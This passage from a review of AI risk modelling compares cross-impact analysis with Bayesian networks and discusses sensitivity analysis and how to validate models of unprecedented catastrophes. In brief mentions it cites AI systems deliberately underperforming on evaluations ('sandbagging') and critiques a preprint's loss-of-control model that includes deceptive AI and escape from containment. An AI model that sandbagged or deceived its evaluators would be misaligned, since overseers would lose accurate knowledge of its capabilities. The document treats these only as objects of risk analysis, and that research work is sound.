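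The result can also depend on a single score. Suppose governments become complacent when the race is mild, so a mild race gives strict oversight −1 instead of +1. Then no scenario is consistent, and updating produces an endless six-step cycle: an intense race leads to frequent incidents, then strict oversight, a mild race, rare incidents, lax oversight and another intense race. Half the scenarios in this cycle have frequent incidents. An analyst who reported only consistent scenarios would miss this cycle, which is probably the model's most interesting feature.

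### Why leaving out scenarios can hide risk

Salo, Tosoni and colleagues (2021), in *Using cross-impact analysis for probabilistic risk assessment*, object to using such lists for safety decisions. Regulators of dangerous facilities usually want conservative estimates, which may be higher than the true risk but must not be lower. The total risk is the sum, over all scenarios, of each scenario's probability multiplied by its chance of disaster, so leaving scenarios out lowers the estimate unless the analyst compensates elsewhere.

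Suppose the consistent scenario in the example has a 60% probability and a 0.5% chance of catastrophe, while the other seven scenarios have a combined probability of 40% and an average chance of catastrophe of 5%. The total risk is then 2.3%, of which 2 percentage points come from the scenarios that the analyst dropped. Looking only at the consistent scenario would give an estimate of 0.5%.

The consistency test can reject nearly every scenario. Salo and colleagues cite an example from Weimer-Jehle's original work in which only 3 of 324 scenarios pass. They also construct small matrices for which no scenario passes, including one with three factors and 27 scenarios. They accept that a careful analyst can add dangerous scenarios back by hand. But because the method has no basis in probability theory, nobody can check whether the additions are sufficient.

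Users of cross-impact balances can reply that the method is meant to find coherent storylines, not to give probabilities. An energy planner may need only three or four internally consistent futures to test a plan against. Ross (2026) largely takes this position in *From transient shocks to unexpected outcomes*, which has not been peer reviewed. Ross reports how often simulated futures end in a given state, but warns that these shares are not scenario probabilities and do not provide the conservative bounds that Salo and colleagues want.

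This is a good defence of the method for planning, but not for estimating risk. A consistent scenario isn't necessarily a likely one, and the scores can't be turned into probabilities. Doubling every score in the example would leave the same scenario consistent. A planner could reasonably use the method to think of combinations that a risk model should include, as long as the model also keeps the inconsistent ones.

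### Bounds on the risk

Salo and colleagues propose a version of cross-impact analysis that keeps every scenario and gives the impacts a meaning in probability theory. They define the impact of one event on another as a ratio:

C = P(A | B) ÷ P(A) = P(A and B) ÷ (P(A) × P(B))

An expert answers the question "how many times more likely does A become if we know that B happens?" A ratio of 1 means that the events are independent. In the four-event network, cut testing is 2.15 times as likely if a theft happens (67% instead of 31%). The ratio is always the same in both directions, so theft is also 2.15 times as likely if testing is cut. Experts therefore need to answer only one question per pair, or 153 questions for 18 events instead of 306. This prevents the contradictions within a pair that Gordon's matrix allows, but the ratio doesn't show which event causes the other.

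Experts can give ranges instead of exact ratios. Many joint distributions may then fit their answers, and an optimisation program searches these for the lowest and highest total risk, which are the bounds. For example, we might keep the four-event network's probabilities for cut testing and theft, and its table for incidents, but not know how closely theft and cut testing are linked.

| What the experts say about theft and cut testing | Lowest risk of an incident | Highest risk of an incident |
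|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2.1% | 4.3% |
| Each makes the other 1.5 to 2.5 times as likely | 3.1% | 3.8% |

In the first row, the lowest figure comes from a distribution in which theft and cut testing never coincide, and the highest from one in which every theft coincides with cut testing. The ratio rules out both extremes. The correct figure in the network, 3.59%, falls within both ranges.

To decide whether a system is safe, Salo and colleagues compare the bounds on its risk with the highest risk that society will tolerate. They consider the system safe if the upper bound is below this limit and unsafe if the lower bound is above it. Otherwise, the analyst asks the experts for more information. With a limit of 4%, the bounds in the first row of the table are too wide to decide, but those in the second row are narrow enough. So experts may be able to determine whether the risk is tolerable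 even if they can't agree on exact numbers.

The same optimisation can prevent contradictions. Before each new question, the program calculates the lowest and highest answers that are consistent with all the experts' earlier answers. An expert who wants to answer outside that range has to revise an earlier answer. The calculation is harder when the marginal probabilities are uncertain, because the ratio then involves the product of two unknown quantities. Salo and colleagues used commercial software that can handle such problems.

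Salo and colleagues tried the method on a nuclear waste repository at Dessel in Belgium. The model has nine factors, including earthquakes, the flow of water and the decay of the concrete. Seven of these have two possible states and two have three, which makes 1,152 scenarios. For each scenario, they had an estimate of the chance that radiation would exceed a safety threshold. They then calculated the upper bound on the total probability three times, adding information each time.

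| Information in the model | Upper bound |
|---|---|
| Ranges for the probability of each state | 57.6% |
| Also ranges for the impacts between linked factors | 57.1% |
| Also near-independence of six factors that nothing else in the model affects | 42.7% |

One of the facts added in the middle row is that a major earthquake makes rapid decay of the barrier between 1.6 and 7 times as likely. This seems important, but knowing it hardly changes the total because major earthquakes have a probability below 1%. The bound fell much further when Salo and colleagues required each pair of the six factors to have a ratio between 0.995 and 1.005. Without that requirement, the program could use probabilities that make the worst states of all six tend to occur together. Such a requirement could be hard to justify for AI risks, since experts who disagree about how the risks are related will rarely be able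 to say that two of them are almost exactly independent.

Salo and colleagues stress that these figures are illustrative and do not indicate whether the Dessel site is safe. They took the example's ranges from an existing Bayesian network, though experts could also have supplied them directly. They report only upper bounds, so a reader can't tell how wide the full range is.

Roponen and Salo start from the same ratio but calculate a single probability for each scenario, even when some of the experts' answers conflict. Analysts can then use these probabilities to build a Bayesian network, as Roponen and Salo did in a study of how 3D printing might affect the Finnish Defence Forces. A single set of probabilities is easier to use than a pair of bounds, but it doesn't show how much the experts left undecided.

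### Simulated panels and random shocks

*AI-Simulated Expert Panels for Socio-Technical Scenarios and Decision Guidance* (Ross and Ross, 2026), which has not been peer reviewed, extends cross-impact balances by using a language model to simulate the experts and by adding random disturbances. It applies both changes to Germany's energy transition. Gemini 3 Flash Preview simulated all five specialists, who debated and agreed on 15 factors with three states each. These factors produce more than 14 million possible scenarios and require 1,890 scores, far more than most human panels would have time to discuss.

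The simulated panel also gave each score a confidence level from 1 to 5. The software turns this level into a standard deviation, from 0.2 for the most certain scores to 1.5 for the least certain, and draws a slightly different matrix for each run. In the AI race example, the safe scenario is consistent only if a mild race doesn't hinder strict oversight, an influence the panel scored at +1. If the panel had little confidence in that score, the scenario would fail the consistency test in about a quarter of runs (assuming a bell curve), whereas with high confidence it would almost never fail.

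Ross and Ross then ran 10,000 simulations from 2025 to 2050 in five-year steps, with two kinds of shock. Structural shocks change the matrix, in case the experts have misunderstood how the factors affect one another. Dynamic shocks change the totals while the factors are updating, and they partly persist from one period to the next. They can switch a factor to another state when the two states have similar totals. The simulations produced many possible histories instead of a short list of end points.

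In a second simulated workshop, ten invented stakeholders, including an industry representative and a civil society group, chose one history for detailed study. They were instructed to prefer futures in which Germany reaches net-zero emissions by 2050, so their choice of such a future is not evidence that Germany will meet that target. Ross and Ross present the chosen history as a basis for further modelling.

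Ross and Ross argue that the method could give poorer regions access to scenario studies at almost no cost. They also kept more than 250,000 words of transcripts, more than most human panels leave behind, so that anyone can check the reasons for each score. But a transcript can't show whether real specialists would have given the same scores, and the earlier doubts about simulated experts apply here too. Ross and Ross suggest that different models could play the different experts and that people could step in at any stage.

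Ross's paper on shocks uses the same German data to separate several reasons why futures differ. One set of 500 runs has an unusually strong shock in 2030, and another has only random shocks. A third compares three matrices that represent different storylines, but the size of the shocks changes too, so the comparison can't isolate the storyline's effect. In the last set, the scores are uncertain and the uncertainty grows over time. There, 14 of 500 runs (2.8%) ended with high emissions, an outcome that was absent or almost absent in the other sets.

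Those 14 runs show that treating the matrix as certain can hide a bad ending. The number of such runs depends heavily on the settings, because the standard deviations double in the second period and triple in the third. If they start at the values in the first study, the least certain scores have a standard deviation of 4.5 by the third period, on a scale of only −3 to +3.

Ross also keeps the inconsistent simulated futures and measures how far each future is from being consistent. In the runs with the strong shock in 2030, the combination of factors was inconsistent in 43% of periods. This share also depends partly on the settings, because the program stopped updating after a fixed number of steps whether or not the factors had settled. But keeping inconsistent futures is better than discarding them for the middle of the AI race example, where incidents are frequent and oversight has not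 yet caught up. An analyst can then examine what happens in those scenarios, although their share of the runs still can't be used as their probability.

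## Which method captures complex interactions better?

A Bayesian network represents complex interactions better than a cross-impact matrix because it can record how any combination of causes affects an event, while the matrix records only how pairs of events affect each other. However, somebody has to decide where the network's arrows go, and the network needs extra events to represent feedback. Several researchers have tried to combine the strengths of both methods.

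### Interactions of three or more events

Suppose two AI systems run neighbouring parts of a power grid. Each has a 50% chance of getting a software update this year, independently of the other. If both get the update, or neither does, they work together. If exactly one gets it, their signals no longer match and the power fails.

The chance of a power failure is 50%. If we learn that the first system got its update, the chance is still 50%, because the outcome then depends on whether the second system got its update. Every pair of events is independent, so a cross-impact matrix would show no interaction, even though the two updates together determine whether the power fails. A Bayesian network records this with two arrows and one table of four rows, in which the chance of a failure is 0%, 100%, 100% and 0%.

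With the pairwise information alone, the chance of a failure when both systems get the update could be anything from 0% to 100%. Cross-impact balances have the same problem. A failure would need a positive total score when only one system gets the update, and a negative one when both or neither do. These conditions can't all be met, because the totals for "only the first" and "only the second" use the same four scores as the totals for "both" and "neither", so the two pairs have the same sum. To represent this pattern, the analyst would have to add another factor, such as "both systems updated".

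A network captures the interaction only if the modeller thinks to include it. One who draws arrows only between events that seem related when considered two at a time would leave out both arrows, and noisy-OR could not reproduce the table.

Such perfect cancellation is rare. More often, each cause has a small effect alone and a large one in combination. *Probabilistic Logics in Foresight*, Panula-Ontto's doctoral thesis at Tampere University, gives an example with three independent causes that have probabilities of 40%, 50% and 60%. The last column below shows what a cross-impact program would calculate if it started from the correct pairwise probabilities, multiplied odds, and adjusted for each cause that doesn't occur.

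| Causes that occur | Correct chance of the effect | Multiplying odds |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 0.5% |
| One | 5% | 3–4% |
| Two | 12.5% | 19–22% |
| All three | 99% | 66% |

The program's figure of 66% for the most dangerous combination is too low, but pairwise questions are only partly to blame. If the causes are independent, the experts' pairwise answers in this example imply that the effect has at least an 81% chance when all three occur. A program consistent with probability theory would therefore do better with the same information. It would still need very accurate answers, such as a 37% chance of the effect given the first cause, and few experts on AI risk could claim that accuracy.

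### How much do the experts have to supply?

For ten yes-or-no events, Gordon's matrix requires 10 initial probabilities and 90 conditional ones. If the answers are coherent, only 45 of the 90 are free, because the chance of A given B determines the chance of B given A. A network in which no event has more than three parents needs at most eight numbers per event, or 80 in total. (The exact maximum is 63, because the ban on loops means that one event has no parents, another has at most one and a third has at most two.)

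The two methods take similar effort for ten events, but the network specifies their joint distribution more fully. That distribution has 1,023 free numbers. A coherent matrix supplies 55 facts about them but does not determine the whole distribution. The network's 63 numbers are enough to calculate all 1,023, because each missing arrow adds an assumption of conditional independence. Someone has to make those assumptions before the experts can fill in any tables, and if the assumptions are wrong, the network will give a precise but misleading answer.

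A matrix saves more work when events have many causes or many possible states. Panula-Ontto compared the number of inputs for three models.

| Model | Bayesian network | Cross-impact matrix |
|---|---|---|
| Simple dependencies | 102 | 120 |
| Same events, more complicated dependencies | 216 | 174 |
| Events with more states | 1,585 | 457 |

These counts are probably too high for the matrix, since analysts normally fill in half of its cells or fewer. In an extreme case, an event and its five parents each have four states, and the event needs a table of 4,096 probabilities. A matrix would describe the same five influences in 80 cells. Panula-Ontto writes that, in his experience, expert groups often want to model systems with dependencies like these.

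Pairwise questions are shorter than questions about a row in a large table, but they aren't necessarily easier. An expert who estimates how much a theft raises the chance of an incident must average over races, safety tests and any other conditions that might differ, whereas a row in a network's table specifies those conditions.

A matrix can also become impractical when its users require coherent probabilities. Panula-Ontto describes SMIC, a French forecasting method that adjusts the experts' probabilities until they obey the laws of probability. Its developers recommend using no more than six events, which is too few for most questions about AI risk.

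### Feedback

Many AI risk scenarios contain feedback loops. For example, a race between developers makes incidents more likely, and an incident may frighten developers or governments into slowing the race.

A cross-impact matrix has a cell for each direction, so experts can enter both influences. A simulation determines whether each event occurs only once per run, and whichever event it determines first affects the other, so an incident that ends a race can't make later incidents less likely. Salo and colleagues' ratios are even less suitable, because each pair of events has only one ratio and the two influences here have opposite signs.

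Cross-impact balances can go round a loop many times, as in the earlier cycle of races, incidents and crackdowns, but the steps don't correspond to years. Zhao (2023), in *An approach to extend Cross-Impact Balance method in multiple timespans*, discusses ways to add real periods. In "dynamic" cross-impact balances, analysts create a new matrix when a factor reaches a threshold, so they may have to consult the experts several times. Zhao instead asks experts for a matrix for every period at the start. The analyst finds the consistent scenarios in each period, chooses the one with the greatest weight, based on how the updating search reaches it, and joins the chosen scenarios into a chain. The choice in one period doesn't depend on the scenario in the period before, so Zhao accepts that the chain could jump from an extremely good scenario to an extremely bad one, and suggests that analysts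 add weights of their own to prevent this.

A Bayesian network can't contain a loop, but a version called a dynamic Bayesian network can represent each year's race and each year's incident as separate events. Arrows run from this year's race to this year's incident, and from both to next year's race. No arrow points back in time, so there is no loop.

Suppose an incident has a 20% chance in a year with a race and a 5% chance in a year without one. A race has a 90% chance of continuing after a quiet year, but only a 50% chance after a year with an incident. If there is a race this year, the chance of an incident next year is:

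- after a quiet year: 0.9 × 20% + 0.1 × 5% = 18.5%
- after an incident: 0.5 × 20% + 0.5 × 5% = 12.5%

The network can also separate an incident's effects from the evidence it provides. Suppose the first year was quiet and nobody can observe whether the race continued into the second. If there is an incident in the second year, the probability that a race was going on that year rises from 90% to 97%, because incidents are more common in races. But incidents also tend to end races, so the probability of a race in the third year is only 49%.

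Suppose that a race doesn't restart once it has ended. Over five years, beginning with a race, the model predicts 0.77 incidents on average, compared with 0.86 if incidents had no effect on the race. The chance of at least one incident is 60% in both cases, because the feedback begins only after the first incident. That is too late if one incident would be an irreversible catastrophe. To represent smaller accidents that make people careful before a catastrophe, a model needs a separate event for those accidents.

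This network needs seven numbers: one for the race in the first year, two for incidents and four for whether there is a race next year, given this year's race and incident. A network without time steps, with an arrow from the race to the incident, needs only three. If each year needs its own tables because the rules change, a five-year model needs 27 numbers. If the effect of an incident lasts two years, next year's race gets another parent and its table doubles to eight rows. An incident in March may also calm the race by June, which a yearly model can't represent. Monthly steps would solve this, but the modeller would have to convert every probability. For example, a 90% chance of continuing for a year becomes about 99.1% for each month.

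Exact calculation also gets harder, because events with a long shared history tend to become dependent on one another, so the program has to handle them in one large cluster.

A simulation often works better when quantities such as money or computing power build up gradually, effects arrive after varying delays, or many developers respond to one another. It follows one possible history at a time and needs rules for what happens next, but does not need a table covering every combination of circumstances. However, like other sampling methods, it handles rare catastrophes poorly. Researchers can also combine the two approaches. *Using Bayesian Networks for Scenario Analysis of Complex Dynamic Models* proposes using a network to develop scenarios for a system dynamics model, a kind of simulation that follows quantities and feedback over time.

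### Evidence and decisions

If a model's weights are found to have been stolen, a user of cross-impact balances can fix that factor and look for scenarios consistent with it. But the scores aren't probabilities, so the user can't calculate from them how likely an incident now is, or whether better security is worth its price. Roponen and Salo point out that methods without probabilities can't be combined with probabilistic risk analysis or expected utility.

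Cross-impact methods that produce a joint distribution don't have this limitation. An analyst can update the distribution on evidence, as in a Bayesian network, and use it to calculate the average loss across all scenarios.

To predict the effect of a policy, however, the analyst also needs to know what causes what, which symmetric ratios don't show. A simulation based on Gordon's matrix can have a different problem. If the program simulates a policy and its intended outcome in random order, the policy comes second in half the runs, too late to affect the outcome, so the analyst has to set the order beforehand.

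| | Bayesian network | Cross-impact analysis with probabilities | Cross-impact balances |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint effects of several causes | In the event's table | Needs special additions | Needs extra factors |
| Inputs for ten yes-or-no events | At most 63 with up to three parents each | 100, or 55 with symmetric ratios | 180 scores |
| Feedback | Needs a copy of the events for each period | Two-way influence in a simulation, but each event occurs at most once | Yes, but the steps aren't years |
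| Updating on evidence | Yes | Yes | No |
| Expected value of a policy | Yes, if the arrows represent causes | Yes, if the analyst adds a causal order | No |

(The 180 scores assume that an event's two states always get opposite scores, as in the earlier example of the AI race.)

The network is better for estimating the probability of an AI catastrophe or deciding how to prevent it. A matrix is more useful at the start of a project, when nobody knows which of 20 or 30 developments affect one another and the experts don't have time to fill in large probability tables.

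### Methods that combine the two

Panula-Ontto's AXIOM is a simulation that borrows from both traditions. Experts assign each factor to a time step and give each of its possible states an initial probability. They describe influences by choosing adjustments from a list instead of giving conditional probabilities. In one set of adjustments, "+3" multiplies the odds of a state by 4.84, about as much as a theft raises the odds of an incident in the four-event network.

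The program then generates many possible worlds. In each one, it goes through the time steps in order and decides the factors within each step in random order. After each decision, it adjusts the probabilities of the remaining factors. Two factors in the same step can therefore influence each other. Experts can also move a factor to a different time step without necessarily changing anything else, whereas moving an event in a Bayesian network can mean asking them for some of its conditional probabilities again.

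AXIOM handles joint effects with an adjustment that applies only when several causes have all occurred. In Panula-Ontto's example, the effect starts with a 1% probability. One adjustment applies once for each cause that occurs, and another applies only if all three occur. The probability rises to 3.7% after one cause, 12.5% after two and 99% after three, very close to the correct figures. This takes three numbers instead of the eight in a full table. The software did not yet include joint adjustments when Panula-Ontto wrote his thesis, though he describes how to add them.

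An AXIOM user updates on evidence by keeping only the simulated worlds that match it, and tests a policy by fixing one factor and rerunning the simulation. A program can also learn a Bayesian network from the simulated worlds, which lets analysts combine the experts' opinions with other data. But the learned network can't contain AXIOM's loops, and analysts may have to use the time steps to decide the direction of some arrows.

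Roponen and Salo's method leads to a network more directly. It also works when experts give contradictory answers, which are hard to avoid. In their example of a fictional island's electricity supply, some plausible ratios between nuclear and renewable power produce probabilities that add up to 101.4%. Their program therefore searches for a joint distribution that matches the experts' marginal probabilities exactly and their ratios as closely as possible.

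The program builds the Bayesian network by adding one factor at a time. Each new factor's parents are the earlier factors that the experts think are relevant to it. The program calculates the new factor's probability for every combination of its parents' states, and these probabilities form the factor's conditional probability table.

In the study of 3D printing for the Finnish Defence Forces, eight experts attended a workshop on 11 factors with three states each, which gives 177,147 scenarios. The experts rated influences from −3 to +3, and Roponen and Salo converted these ratings to ratios between one third and three. Some answers were impossible. For example, the experts thought that stable growth in the industry would raise the probability of at least one level of printing costs without lowering that of any other, but those probabilities have to add up to 100%. The program still found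 a distribution in 3.9 seconds on a laptop. An alternative method that fitted all the scenarios at once ran out of memory with only tens of thousands of them.

The network let users fix some factors and see how others changed. If the global and Finnish 3D-printing industries stagnated, printed spare parts were unlikely to matter to the military. In the most likely future for those industries, the parts were very likely to matter in a crisis but not in peacetime. Roponen and Salo concluded that the military would have to prepare in advance to use them, because such use was unlikely to develop without deliberate effort.

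The same approach could work for AI risk, but questions about rare catastrophes would need a scale that allows much larger ratios. In the four-event network, a theft makes an incident 4.1 times as likely, which is already beyond the top of the Finnish scale.

A finished table can also make the experts seem to have said more than they did. In the four-event network, suppose they give correct marginal probabilities and ratios for cut testing, theft and incidents. The chance of an incident when both causes occur must then be between 19% and 22% (the true value is 20%), but the chance after a theft alone could be anything from 0% to 6%. For the two power-grid systems, Roponen and Salo's program would probably put 50% in all four rows, because it starts from equal probabilities and the experts' ratios don't require it to change them.

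Roponen and Salo partly address this by showing how to search for other distributions that fit the program's ratios equally well. If the analyst knows the value of each scenario, the same search can find the highest and lowest expected utility those distributions allow. If a policy looks good at both values, the missing information may not matter. They also note that users could add a question about a particular combination of three or more factors, although asking about all such combinations would take too long.

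The arrows in such a network need separate justification because the ratios are compatible with any order of developments. Roponen and Salo chose a reasonable order, introducing global developments first, then Finnish ones, then those inside the military.

Turoff and Bañuls (2011) combine cross-impact analysis with interpretive structural modelling, which turns a table of influences into a diagram arranged in levels. This could help a group draft the arrows of a Bayesian network, though they would still have to break any loops in the draft before using it.

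### Has anyone tested their accuracy?

In *Risk assessment at AGI companies*, Koessler and Schuett (2023) review ten techniques from other industries that companies trying to build AGI could use. They encourage these companies to try cross-impact analysis before particularly important decisions, such as releasing a new model. For example, a company could ask how a release would affect its rivals' releases and the founding of new AI companies. They suggest starting with the company's own experts and existing software, and asking the experts for probabilities instead of scores.

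They also describe a study in which Kilian and colleagues used cross-impact analysis to build four groups of AI futures, each with different risks. In one, progress is slow and countries turn inward, while in another, progress is fast and a country outside the West leads. This is a sensible use of the method because it shows which situations a company or government should prepare for without estimating how likely they are.

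Koessler and Schuett found theoretical arguments that cross-impact analysis should be accurate, but no empirical studies. One argument is that forecasters might do better if they had to consider how events affect one another and make their answers consistent. The evidence for the Delphi method is also limited, though somewhat better. In the one long-term study they found, a Delphi panel correctly predicted whether 14 of 18 developments in US mental health care would occur over 30 years. They also warn that cross-impact simulations concentrate on the most likely scenarios and may neglect extreme outcomes, a serious drawback for catastrophic risk.

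Some studies have compared versions of cross-impact analysis. *Cross-impact analysis experimentation using two techniques to revise marginal probabilities* (Mphahlele, Olugbara and colleagues, 2011) compared a simulation with a method based on difference equations. Such a comparison can show whether the choice of technique changes the results, but not which technique predicts real events better.

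*Refining a probabilistic cross-impact methodology for scenario analysis* (Haapasalo, 2025) tested a change to Roponen and Salo's method. In the original, a multiplier of 2 doubles an event's probability, which is impossible if the event already has a 60% chance. In the new version, the same multiplier doubles the odds, so 60% becomes 75%. Over 100 runs, the two versions gave similar probabilities for the most likely scenarios but significantly different ones for the rest. Haapasalo saw no practical advantage in the new version and considered both usable. The disagreement is more worrying for AI risk, because catastrophes will often be among the less likely scenarios.

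There seems to be no published test of whether people forecast real events better with a cross-impact matrix or with a Bayesian network. Researchers can test forecasting methods against real outcomes even when the events are unusual. *Relative performance of methods for forecasting Special Events* (Nikolopoulos, Litsa and colleagues, 2014) compared the Delphi method, group discussion and structured analogies, in which forecasters look for similar past cases. Structured analogies were on average 8.4% more accurate than unaided judgement. The comparison did not include cross-impact analysis.

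A Bayesian network can represent more complex interactions than a pairwise model, but it requires experts to estimate probabilities for particular combinations of events. If those estimates are poor enough, the pairwise model could produce better forecasts. A fair test would give the experts using each method the same amount of time, because someone who can answer 50 pairwise questions carefully may have to rush through a network's larger tables.

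## How can a model of unprecedented events be checked?

An insurer can compare a flood model with decades of flood records, but no AI catastrophe has happened to compare a model with, and the model is supposed to help prevent one. Jackson and colleagues explain in their workshop paper that nobody can show a model is accurate without outcomes, but waiting for them would defeat the model's purpose.

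Waiting to see whether an incident occurs might not teach us much about which model is right. The four-event network gives an incident a 3.59% chance. If a rival model gives it a 10% chance, the probability of no incident by the deadline is about 96% under the first model and 90% under the second, so a quiet period would be only weak evidence for the first. If governments acted on the warning, a quiet period could also mean either that they succeeded or that there was never much danger. The remaining checks are partial, but each can catch some kinds of error.

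### Which numbers matter most?

Sensitivity analysis means changing a model's inputs to see how much the results change. In the four-event network, the chance of an incident is 20% if testing is cut and a theft occurs. Doubling this to 40% raises the total risk from 3.59% to 6.06%. The chance of an incident when neither happens is 0.2%, and doubling that raises the total only to 3.71%.

But experts know some numbers much better than others, so changing them all by the same proportion can be misleading. The 0.2% stands for every cause outside the diagram, and an expert could easily be wrong about it by a factor of ten. Raising it to 2% brings the total to 4.72%.

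A number can also change the total risk without changing the decision. With the 2% figure, better security removes 1.26 percentage points of risk instead of 1.33, so a government that would lose 1,000 units in an incident should still pay 10 units for the security. But if the 20% figure should be below 15.6%, the government should not buy the security, even though the total risk would fall only to about 3.0%.

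Changing one number at a time misses combined effects. Raising the chance of a race from 30% to 60% adds 2.76 percentage points to the total, and raising the 20% to 40% adds 2.47. Making both changes adds 7.60, which is more than the sum. Shapley values, a method from game theory, divide such a joint increase by averaging what each change adds over every possible order. The race adds 2.76 points if it comes first and 5.13 if it comes second, so its share is 3.9 points. The other change gets 3.7. (SaferAI's use of logarithms to divide the rise in cyber losses is the same idea for factors that simply multiply.)

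The workshop participants suggested checking whether the ranking of the inputs stays the same when different experts supply the numbers. Here the ranking changes if another expert thinks the chance of a race could rise only to 50%, because the race then gets 2.6 points and the other change gets 3.3. A stable ranking would be reassuring, but it could still be wrong because all the experts would be filling in the same diagram.

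### When the diagram is wrong

The analysis so far has varied only the model's nine numbers. The structure, meaning which events and arrows belong in the diagram, is also uncertain, and varying the numbers will never reveal a missing arrow.

Suppose a modeller suspects that the network leaves out some danger. She could raise the chance of an incident with neither cause to 2%, as before. Or she could add the missing arrow from the race to the incident, and assume that a race has a 5% chance of causing an incident directly, independently of the other causes. The table shows the total risk in four versions of the network, and how much would remain if a policy completely prevented one of the causes.

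| Version | Total risk | No race | No cut testing | No theft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.59% | 0.83% | 0.90% | 1.38% |
| 40% chance with both causes | 6.06% | 0.93% | 0.90% | 1.38% |
| 2% chance with neither cause | 4.72% | 2.37% | 2.37% | 2.62% |
| Arrow from race to incident | 4.94% | 0.83% | 2.37% | 2.83% |

The last two versions have similar total risks but different implications for policy, because preventing the race removes half of the risk in one and five-sixths in the other.

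Some structural errors could affect many models at once. Murray and colleagues note that their results assume tests of AI systems are accurate. If testers fail to bring out a system's full abilities, or the system deliberately performs badly ("sandbagging"), every model that relies on the scores will underestimate the risk. They expect that if a network included this failure as an event, its probability would matter more than any other number.

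### A very narrow interval

A preprint from June 2026 estimates a 12.8% chance that people will lose control of advanced AI by 2070, with a 90% interval of 11.3% to 14.4%, which is remarkably narrow for an event without precedent.

The preprint uses a "bowtie" diagram, with loss of control in the middle, six threats on the left and six consequences on the right. Each threat has barriers between it and the loss of control. For example, the preprint gives deceptive AI a 20% chance of arising, and gives the three barriers against it a 60%, 50% and 45% chance of failing. Multiplying these gives 2.7%, and adding the results for all six threats gives the total chance of loss of control. Each input also has a lowest and a highest value. The calculation was run 1,000 times with random values from these ranges, and the interval contains the middle 90% of the results.

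The interval is narrow largely because the computer drew each input independently, so high and low values tended to cancel out, yet the preprint treats the narrowness as a sign of robustness. The total would be 4.3% if every input were at the bottom of its range and 30.1% if every input were at the top. In the preprint's own sensitivity analysis, changing only the probabilities of the six threats varies the total between 8.2% and 17.9%, a range that extends well outside the interval.

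The interval also depends on the diagram being correct. A seventh threat as dangerous as the average of the six would raise the total to about 15%, which is above the interval. The preprint also assumes that barriers fail independently. If the barriers against each threat failed together as often as their probabilities allow, the total would be about 38%. The preprint acknowledges that correlated failures could raise the risk, but the interval doesn't account for them.

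The ranges are partly guesswork. The preprint gives attempts to contain an AI a 50% to 70% chance of failing. One basis for this estimate is a role-playing game in which a person pretending to be an AI tries to persuade a human guard to release it.

### Seven kinds of validity

*A proposed validation framework for expert elicited Bayesian Networks* (Pitchforth and Mengersen, 2013) describes checks that need no outcome data. Pitchforth and Mengersen developed the checks while modelling how long arriving passengers take to get through Australian airports. Most of the ideas come from psychometrics, which measures things that can't be observed directly, such as intelligence. The AI examples in the table are not from the paper.

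| Kind of validity | Question | Example for AI risk |
|---|---|---|
| Nomological | Does the model fit into existing research? | A model of an AI race should connect with research on arms races |
| Face | Does it look right to experts? | Security specialists judge whether a race really makes theft ten times as likely |
| Content | Does it include everything relevant and nothing else? | The four-event network ignores developers who publish their weights, which makes theft unnecessary |
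| Concurrent | Does part of it match the same part of another model? | Compare the theft of weights with a model of other corporate data theft |
| Convergent | Does it resemble models of similar systems? | Compare rushed AI releases with rushed aircraft designs |
| Discriminant | Does it differ from models of different systems? | A model of AI misuse should differ from one of random equipment failures, because attackers adapt |
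| Predictive | Does it behave as the real system would? | Better defences should not make attacks more successful |

Content validity also requires an event's states to cover every possibility. The expert survey's harm levels would fail this check because none of them covers harms between $10 billion and $100 billion.

Pitchforth and Mengersen consider face validity the weakest of the seven, especially when modellers ask the experts who built the model to judge it, since people rarely disagree with their own judgement. They suggest having one group of experts build the model and another check it. If there are too few experts for that, the modeller can ask them to assess their own answers as a rival would. The June 2026 preprint has a similar weakness, because it reports that its result agrees with published expert estimates but took its inputs from much of the same literature.

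Even without observed outcomes, a modeller can test a model's predictive validity by checking how it behaves in situations where the answer is obvious. In the airport model, if no passengers arrive, the chance that none are processed must be 100%. The preprint does badly on a test of this kind. It reports an average severity of 1.85 out of 10 and describes this as the severity once people have lost control. But its formula also multiplies by the 12.8% chance of losing control. If we set that chance to 100%, the preprint's central values give a severity of 14, which is above the scale's maximum. The reported average is therefore low mostly because it includes the chance that people never lose control.

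Murray and colleagues ran behavioural tests on their simulated experts, whose estimates reflected how hard the hacking puzzles were for people and changed in the right direction when the attackers became more skilled or the defences improved. The estimates also closely matched those of one of two groups of human experts. However, the simulated experts were less consistent in SaferAI's full cyber models.

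In another test, outside experts see several versions of a model and try to pick out the one the original experts produced. For AI risk, they could compare the original incident table with one filled in by noisy-OR. If they can't tell which is the original, it may not capture anything that specialists recognise.

Pitchforth and Mengersen treat the tests as cumulative evidence, because a model rarely passes or fails conclusively. Pitchforth, Wu and Mengersen (2014) applied the framework to a real case in *Applying a validation framework to a working airport terminal model*. Airport staff can at least compare such a model with how passengers move through the terminal. A model of AI risk, however, could do well on all seven kinds of validity and still give a probability of 20% when it should be 2%.

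### Intermediate events and near misses

Some of a network's events can happen, or fail to happen, long before any catastrophe, so researchers can check predictions about them. They can also test individual steps in experiments. For instance, they can give novice hackers access to an AI system, measure how much better they do than novices without it, and compare the result with the network's estimate. Murray and colleagues want to publish their predictions before such experiments, so that nobody can adjust them afterwards.

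Real attacks can also provide evidence. One of SaferAI's models predicts that once AI can solve all the tasks in BountyBench, each gang that both steals and encrypts its victims' data will carry out many more attacks. Murray and colleagues think security firms should be able to see the increase. They also say that if a model predicted a tenfold rise in damage and none appeared, this would be strong evidence against the model. However, AI systems and attack rates are changing at the same time, so it's hard to attribute a trend to a particular level of AI ability. Sources also disagree about how much damage attacks cause.

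An event tests a model only if the forecast was made before the event happened. For example, Jackson and colleagues' paper on cyber thresholds describes a largely automated espionage campaign of November 2025. A modeller would deserve some credit for having given such a campaign a 60% chance in January 2025, but none for adding it to a network that December.

Intermediate events mainly test the early parts of a network. Suppose two modellers agree about races, testing and theft, but one gives an incident a 20% chance when both causes are present and the other gives it 2%. Their estimates of the total risk are 3.59% and 1.36%, yet they make the same predictions about thefts. To decide between them, we would need cases with both causes. The first modeller would give ten such cases an 11% chance of passing without an incident, and the second would give them 82%. Ten cases without an incident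 would therefore be fairly good evidence for the second modeller, but each case would risk a catastrophe.

Near misses, in which something goes wrong without causing a disaster, are a safer source of evidence. They can be ambiguous, because a thief who steals a model but does no harm with it may have been stopped by a good safeguard or by bad luck. Jackson and colleagues also note that near misses in AI are poorly documented. Participants in their workshop wanted an independent body to collect reports on AI. They cited NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System, which collects reports independently because companies hesitated to share data with their regulator.

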